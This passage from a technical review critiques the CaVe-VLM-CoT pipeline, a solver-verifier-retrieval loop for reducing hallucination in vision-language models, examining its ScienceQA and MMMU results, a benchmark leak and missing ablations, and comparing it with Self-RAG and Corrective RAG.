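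The Verifier, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the image, the passages and the whole chain. It checks whether each cited passage exists and supports its claim, and whether any observation contradicts the image. It quotes each faulty claim, names the fault, and gives a verdict, a confidence level and its own answer (a letter or "inconclusive"). The Verifier's numbered list of passages has to match the Solver's exactly, because if the lists differ by one entry, correct citations point to the wrong passages and look fabricated.

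Suppose the Solver wrote that the mouth points up and chose A. A good Verifier would quote that claim, explain what the photo shows and reject the answer. The system then adds this feedback to the Extractor's prompt, along with the earlier queries so that the Extractor doesn't repeat them, and runs the pipeline again, making up to three attempts.

In normal operation the three large models always pick the most probable token, so running them again on the same input would give the same answer. The Solver therefore needs different passages to do better on a second attempt. New passages work well if the Solver identified the mouth's position correctly but lacked the information that a mouth on the underside indicates a bottom feeder. If it got the position wrong, more text about bottom feeders may not correct that error.

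### Results on ScienceQA and MMMU

Rao and colleagues tested three versions on 1,000 questions from ScienceQA. AIS is their automatic measure of how many factual sentences a retrieved passage supports, and CaVeScore is their weighted total. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Solver alone | Solver with retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.0 | 70.4 | 87.1 |
| AIS | 12.5 | 31.8 | 40.8 |
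| Citation precision | 0.0 | 24.9 | 54.3 |
| CaVeScore | 31.4 | 40.4 | 56.6 |

Retrieval made more sentences traceable to a source but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to distracting passages, though with 1,000 questions it could be chance. The 16.7-point rise from the second version to the full system is far too large to be chance.

The conditions on ScienceQA were favourable for retrieval. *Learn to Explain* (2022), which introduced the benchmark, reports 21,208 questions that share 261 different lectures. Each lecture gives the general knowledge needed for a whole class of questions, and these lectures make up the local collection. Rao and colleagues kept the lecture out of the Extractor's prompt, so the system had to find it, but for most questions the collection contained a lecture written to help with that kind of question.

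Even so, the hit rate was only 30.4%. A search counts as a hit if at least one retrieved passage has a similarity above 0.5 to the question combined with its correct answer. This measure may miss useful passages that don't closely resemble the question and answer. For example, a general lecture on how body shape relates to diet might help with the fish question.

On 500 university-level questions from MMMU, accuracy was 55.2%, the hit rate 8.2% and CaVeScore 35.7%. MMMU has no lectures, so the system depended more on the web. Because the retrieval scores fell much further than accuracy, Rao and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the collection's coverage rather than the reasoning.

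Poor coverage is surely part of the explanation, but MMMU's questions are also harder, and every one includes a figure. Shrinking a chart or a microscope image to 224 × 224 pixels may make its labels unreadable, and no collection of text would restore them. At Qwen's rate of one visual token per 28 × 28 pixels, the Verifier gets 64 tokens for the whole figure, while Qwen's developers give 256 to 1,280 as an example of a balanced setting. The comparison of the three versions covers only ScienceQA, so it is unknown whether the pipeline did better on MMMU than its Solver would have alone.

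The MMMU test also has a leak. Its 500 questions come from two parts of the benchmark, one of which includes written explanations of the answers. Rao and colleagues put these explanations into the searchable collection, so for questions from that part, the system could look up an explanation of the answer it was supposed to work out. The effect is probably limited, since 8.2% of 500 questions is only 41 hits, but the result would be cleaner without them.

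### A strong verifier that was never tested alone

The full system adds the Injector, the Verifier and the loop to the version with plain retrieval, and the Verifier also proposes answers. Rao and colleagues describe cases where the Verifier overrides a Solver that was right, so the Verifier's judgment evidently affects the final answer. The Injector only adds citations, so it can improve the citation scores but is an unlikely source of the 16.7-point gain in accuracy. The remaining candidates are the new searches and the Verifier's own knowledge of the answers.

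The Verifier has almost three times as many parameters as the Solver, and published scores suggest it is much better at answering these questions. The table compares the pipeline with single models. Two figures for the same model come from different tests.

| System | ScienceQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 87.1 | 55.2 |
| Its Solver alone | 73.0 | – |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the Solver's base model | 84.0 | – |
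| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.4, 89.0 | 51.2, 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the Verifier | – | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.2 | – |

Qwen's own evaluation of the 32B model reports an MMMU score of 70 but doesn't include ScienceQA. The best available guide is the 7B model from the same family, which scored 84.4% on ScienceQA in *From Stages to States* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and 89.0% in *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025). The 32B model would probably do at least as well, so it might match or beat the whole pipeline without any retrieval.

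In the more direct comparison, on MMMU, the pipeline scored almost 15 points less than the published result for its Verifier, the 32B model. Scores depend heavily on test conditions. Qwen reports 58.6% for the 7B model, while the developers of vLLM, software for running such models, report 51.2% on their *Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct* page. But if the 32B model lost the same 7.4 points under less favourable conditions, it would still score 62.6%, which is higher than the pipeline's score. The pipeline may well have made its strongest component worse, either because the images were so small or because a weaker model wrote the answers the Verifier had to judge.

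The Solver's 73.0% is also surprisingly low. Xu and colleagues included about 5,600 ScienceQA questions in LLaVA-CoT's training data, yet the Solver scored 11 points below the published result of LLaVA-CoT's base model. Rao and colleagues used a compressed version of LLaVA-CoT, tiny images and a strict output format, any of which could have lowered accuracy. The full system scored only about three points above the base model's published result, so much of the apparent improvement could come from regaining accuracy lost to this setup.

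Four further comparisons would show where the gain comes from:

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The 32B model answering directly, with the same images | Whether the pipeline beats its own Verifier |
| One pass, with the Verifier's answer as the final one | How much a second opinion adds without a new search |
| New searches after a rejection, but without feedback | Whether the feedback improves the queries |
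| A majority vote over several Solver answers | How much extra attempts add without a verifier |

When Rao and colleagues used a smaller model as the Verifier, the full system gained 4.3 points over plain retrieval instead of 16.7. They take this as evidence that the loop works once the Verifier is good enough. But a larger model both gives better feedback and knows more of the answers, so the result doesn't show which of the two explains the larger gain. They call the smaller model Qwen2.5-VL-8B, but the family has no model of that size, so it is unclear which one they used.

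The smaller Verifier's feedback scored zero on every question, and Rao and colleagues call the loop inert in that version. Accuracy still rose by 4.3 points. Some of that rise may be chance, but if it is real, something other than useful feedback caused it and could also explain part of the larger gain.

Cleaner comparisons are feasible. Yu and colleagues trained models to revise their own reasoning repeatedly, without retrieval or a separate critic, and measured the effect of each part of the training. On their own benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B scored 79.0% with the basic version of the training. Adding repeated revision raised this to 79.5%, adding practice on the model's own earlier attempts raised it to 81.1%, and adding both raised it to 81.9%. On ScienceQA, revision added at most 0.54 points, even though the paper reports the best of up to nine rounds. Those models already scored close to the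 maximum, so a weaker Solver might gain more.

*RoSci* (2026) compares its pipeline with single models. The pipeline checks the premises of a science question, then answers it, asks for clarification or rejects it. It scored 44.77 on the paper's robustness benchmark, compared with 31.95 for the best single model. That benchmark contains questions with wrong or missing information, so the result reflects how well a system decides when to answer and can't be transferred to ordinary ScienceQA questions.

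### The argument behind the design

Rao and colleagues' case for the pipeline rests on four premises:

1. Hallucination is a failure of grounding.
2. Citations on every step expose it.
3. A verifier can detect it.
4. A new search can repair it.

They state the first premise strongly, calling hallucination "a grounding failure, not a generation defect". The first half is true by definition, but the premise is too simple as an account of causes. In PVFH-Bench's licence-plate example, Qwen3.5-Plus stated the evidence and then contradicted it. Ahmed and colleagues greatly reduced mirages by changing what models learned to do when the image was blank or wrong, which suggests that generation is part of the problem. The premise fits best where the model lacks a fact that a text could supply.

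The second premise holds only for steps that have citations, and most don't. The full system's citation recall of 0.241 means that, on average, at least three quarters of the factual sentences in an answer had no citation, even after the Injector ran. The Verifier's instructions focus on cited claims, so it had no passage to check for most factual sentences. The label "From domain knowledge" helps here, since readers at least get a warning.

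Citations to the image are even less informative, because they give the image's number but no region. For a question with one photo, the citation is always the same. Rao and colleagues tried retrieving parts of images, either by cutting the image into overlapping patches or by having an object detector propose regions. Both methods gave worse results than text retrieval alone, so they dropped both and gave the Solver the whole image. They acknowledge that visual evidence therefore lacks the guarantees that cited text has.

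Rao and colleagues report that the 32B Verifier's decisions were right 52.5% of the time and the smaller Verifier's were right 9.9% of the time. They counted a decision as right if it matched an automatic label, which marks an answer as acceptable when it meets conditions for accuracy, citation precision and AIS. No person judged whether the answers deserved acceptance.

Few answers may have been acceptable, because each had to meet all three conditions. If only 9.9% were, a verifier that accepted every answer would score 9.9%, which is one possible explanation of the smaller model's result, and a verifier that rejected every answer would score 90.1%. A coin toss would score 50% whatever the share of acceptable answers, so Rao and colleagues' comparison with chance is correct, but always giving the same verdict could score much higher. The 52.5% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing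 that share. The published averages don't narrow it down much, because a mean citation precision of 0.543 allows up to 78% of the answers to reach the required 0.7.

The Verifier may also be better than these figures suggest. It agrees with an automatic signal on whether an answer contains hallucinations for only 30.9% of answers. That signal flags an answer when the retrieved text fails to support more than 30% of its factual sentences. But the Verifier is instructed not to flag common knowledge, paraphrases of the question or claims with partial support, and it can accept observations that only the image supports. These different definitions made some disagreement inevitable. A sample of answers that people had checked against the image and the passages would show how good the Verifier is.

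The fourth premise, that a new search can repair a hallucination, rests on the 16.7-point gain, but the Verifier's own answers might also explain that gain. The MMMU results suggest a limit. If more than nine searches in ten don't produce a hit, the system often has nothing relevant to search with or to find, and a better query can't retrieve a text that isn't in the collection. Adding the web makes the collection larger, but Rao and colleagues warn that it also exposes the system to misinformation. A false page can entail a false claim, and the Verifier would then have a reason to accept the claim.

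A useful test would count how many rejected answers a new search corrects, separately for each type of error. Suppose the Verifier rejects 100 wrong answers caused by a missing fact and another 100 caused by a misread image. If new searches corrected 40 of the first group and 5 of the second, the loop would be working as designed, by supplying missing facts. Similar numbers in both groups would suggest that the corrections came from the Verifier's own knowledge or from a general benefit of trying again.

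### Limits that Rao and colleagues acknowledge

Rao and colleagues regard the Verifier as the main constraint. Its most common failure is to reject a correct answer without naming a better one, which leads the system to discard the correct answer. They suggest keeping the Solver's answer in such cases. On a multiple-choice test this can only help, because "inconclusive" never earns a point. The benefit is less clear for someone who relies on the answer, since they would receive one that the Verifier had just rejected. It would make sense to show them the Verifier's objection as well.

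Both benchmarks are multiple-choice, and Rao and colleagues don't know whether the results would hold for open questions or much longer chains. The design also relies on this format: the Extractor writes queries for each option, and the consistency check and the Verifier both choose among the options. If the user asked where the fish feeds without giving options, the system would have to generate "at the surface" and "on the bottom" itself.

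They also infer from the "hallucination rates" of 59.2% on ScienceQA and 83.5% on MMMU that the system often reaches right answers for partly wrong reasons. That may be true, but the rates aren't enough to show it, because they include correct descriptions of the image that no retrieved text supports. Every MMMU question has a figure, so its answers probably contain more of these descriptions, which would raise the rate even if the reasoning were sound.

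They warn that a well-cited answer can still be wrong and that citation markers may lead people to trust it without checking. Ding and colleagues' experiment with random links supports this worry.

### Self-RAG: one model that rates its own sentences

CaVe-VLM-CoT divides the work between separate models. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) had earlier trained a single language model, *Self-RAG*, to do most of it. Self-RAG handles only text, so it can't check an observation about a photo, but it is an influential alternative for the textual part. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) still used Self-RAG as a strong baseline.

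Self-RAG adds special markers to the model's vocabulary, which the model writes in the same way as words. Before each sentence, a marker indicates whether to search. If the answer is yes, a separate retriever finds several passages, and the model writes one candidate sentence for each. Further markers rate whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the response is on a scale from 1 to 5. The score of a candidate is

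score = p + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Here p is the probability of the sentence, and each of the other terms is the probability the model gives to the best rating. In an invented example, a sentence based on a passage about mouth position might have p = 0.2, relevance 0.9, support 0.8 and usefulness 0.6, for a total of 2.2. A sentence based on a passage about aquarium pumps, with values of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in the same order, would get 0.9. The system keeps the two highest-scoring continuations after each sentence and returns the highest-scoring complete answer.

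To teach the model these ratings, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 rate between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each kind. They trained a critic on those ratings and used it to insert markers into 150,000 training examples. The final model, based on Llama 2, learned from these examples to write the markers itself, so it doesn't need the critic when it answers.

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter version had 66.9% citation precision and 67.8% citation recall. The same base model, trained on the same questions and answers without markers or passages, had only 5.0% precision and 7.5% recall when it received passages at test time. Much of that gap must come from learning to cite at all. ChatGPT with retrieval is a fairer comparison, and it had slightly lower precision (65.1%) but higher recall (76.6%).

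Better citations didn't bring more correct answers on ASQA. Self-RAG scored 30.0% on a strict measure of whether the expected answers appeared in the text, compared with 31.0% for the model without markers and 40.7% for ChatGPT. Self-RAG did better than the model without markers on PopQA, which asks short questions about obscure subjects, scoring 54.9% against 48.7%. The value of checking support therefore seems to depend on the task.

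Asai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Results on ASQA got worse when the system chose between sentences without the support rating, and when it always used only the first passage. Giving the support rating more weight improved citation precision but made the text less fluent. These experiments show what individual parts contribute, which the three versions of CaVe-VLM-CoT don't.

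Self-RAG has an advantage over CaVe-VLM-CoT in how it produces citations. It writes each candidate sentence with one particular passage in its input and cites that passage, whereas CaVe-VLM-CoT's Injector picks a passage after the sentence is written. Self-RAG can still write a sentence from what it learned in training, so even its citations don't prove that the passage influenced the sentence.

Its weakness is that the model rates its own work. If the model misunderstands a passage when writing, it may misunderstand the passage again when rating the result. In a check of 50 samples, human annotators mostly agreed with the model's ratings of relevance and support. This is encouraging, but 50 samples are too few to reveal much about rare errors. CaVe-VLM-CoT's Verifier is a different and larger model than its Solver, so it is more likely to notice such a mistake.

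The two systems also respond differently to poor support. Self-RAG chooses the best of its candidate sentences or discards those it rated unsupported. It can search again for the next sentence, but a low rating doesn't lead to a better query for the current one. CaVe-VLM-CoT was designed to retrieve again when verification fails, a step that Rao and colleagues say earlier methods lack.

Corrective RAG, a related method (not connected to the CRAG-MM benchmark), already had part of that loop. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the method grades each retrieved passage as correct, ambiguous or incorrect before the model answers. If none is correct, it searches the web, and if some are, it removes their irrelevant sentences. For the fish question, it would grade the passages as incorrect because they were all about aquarium pumps, but it wouldn't check the model's claim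 that "the mouth points up", because it doesn't review the finished answer. CaVe-VLM-CoT adds a new search triggered by a particular claim in the answer, although the published comparisons don't yet show how much that search contributes.
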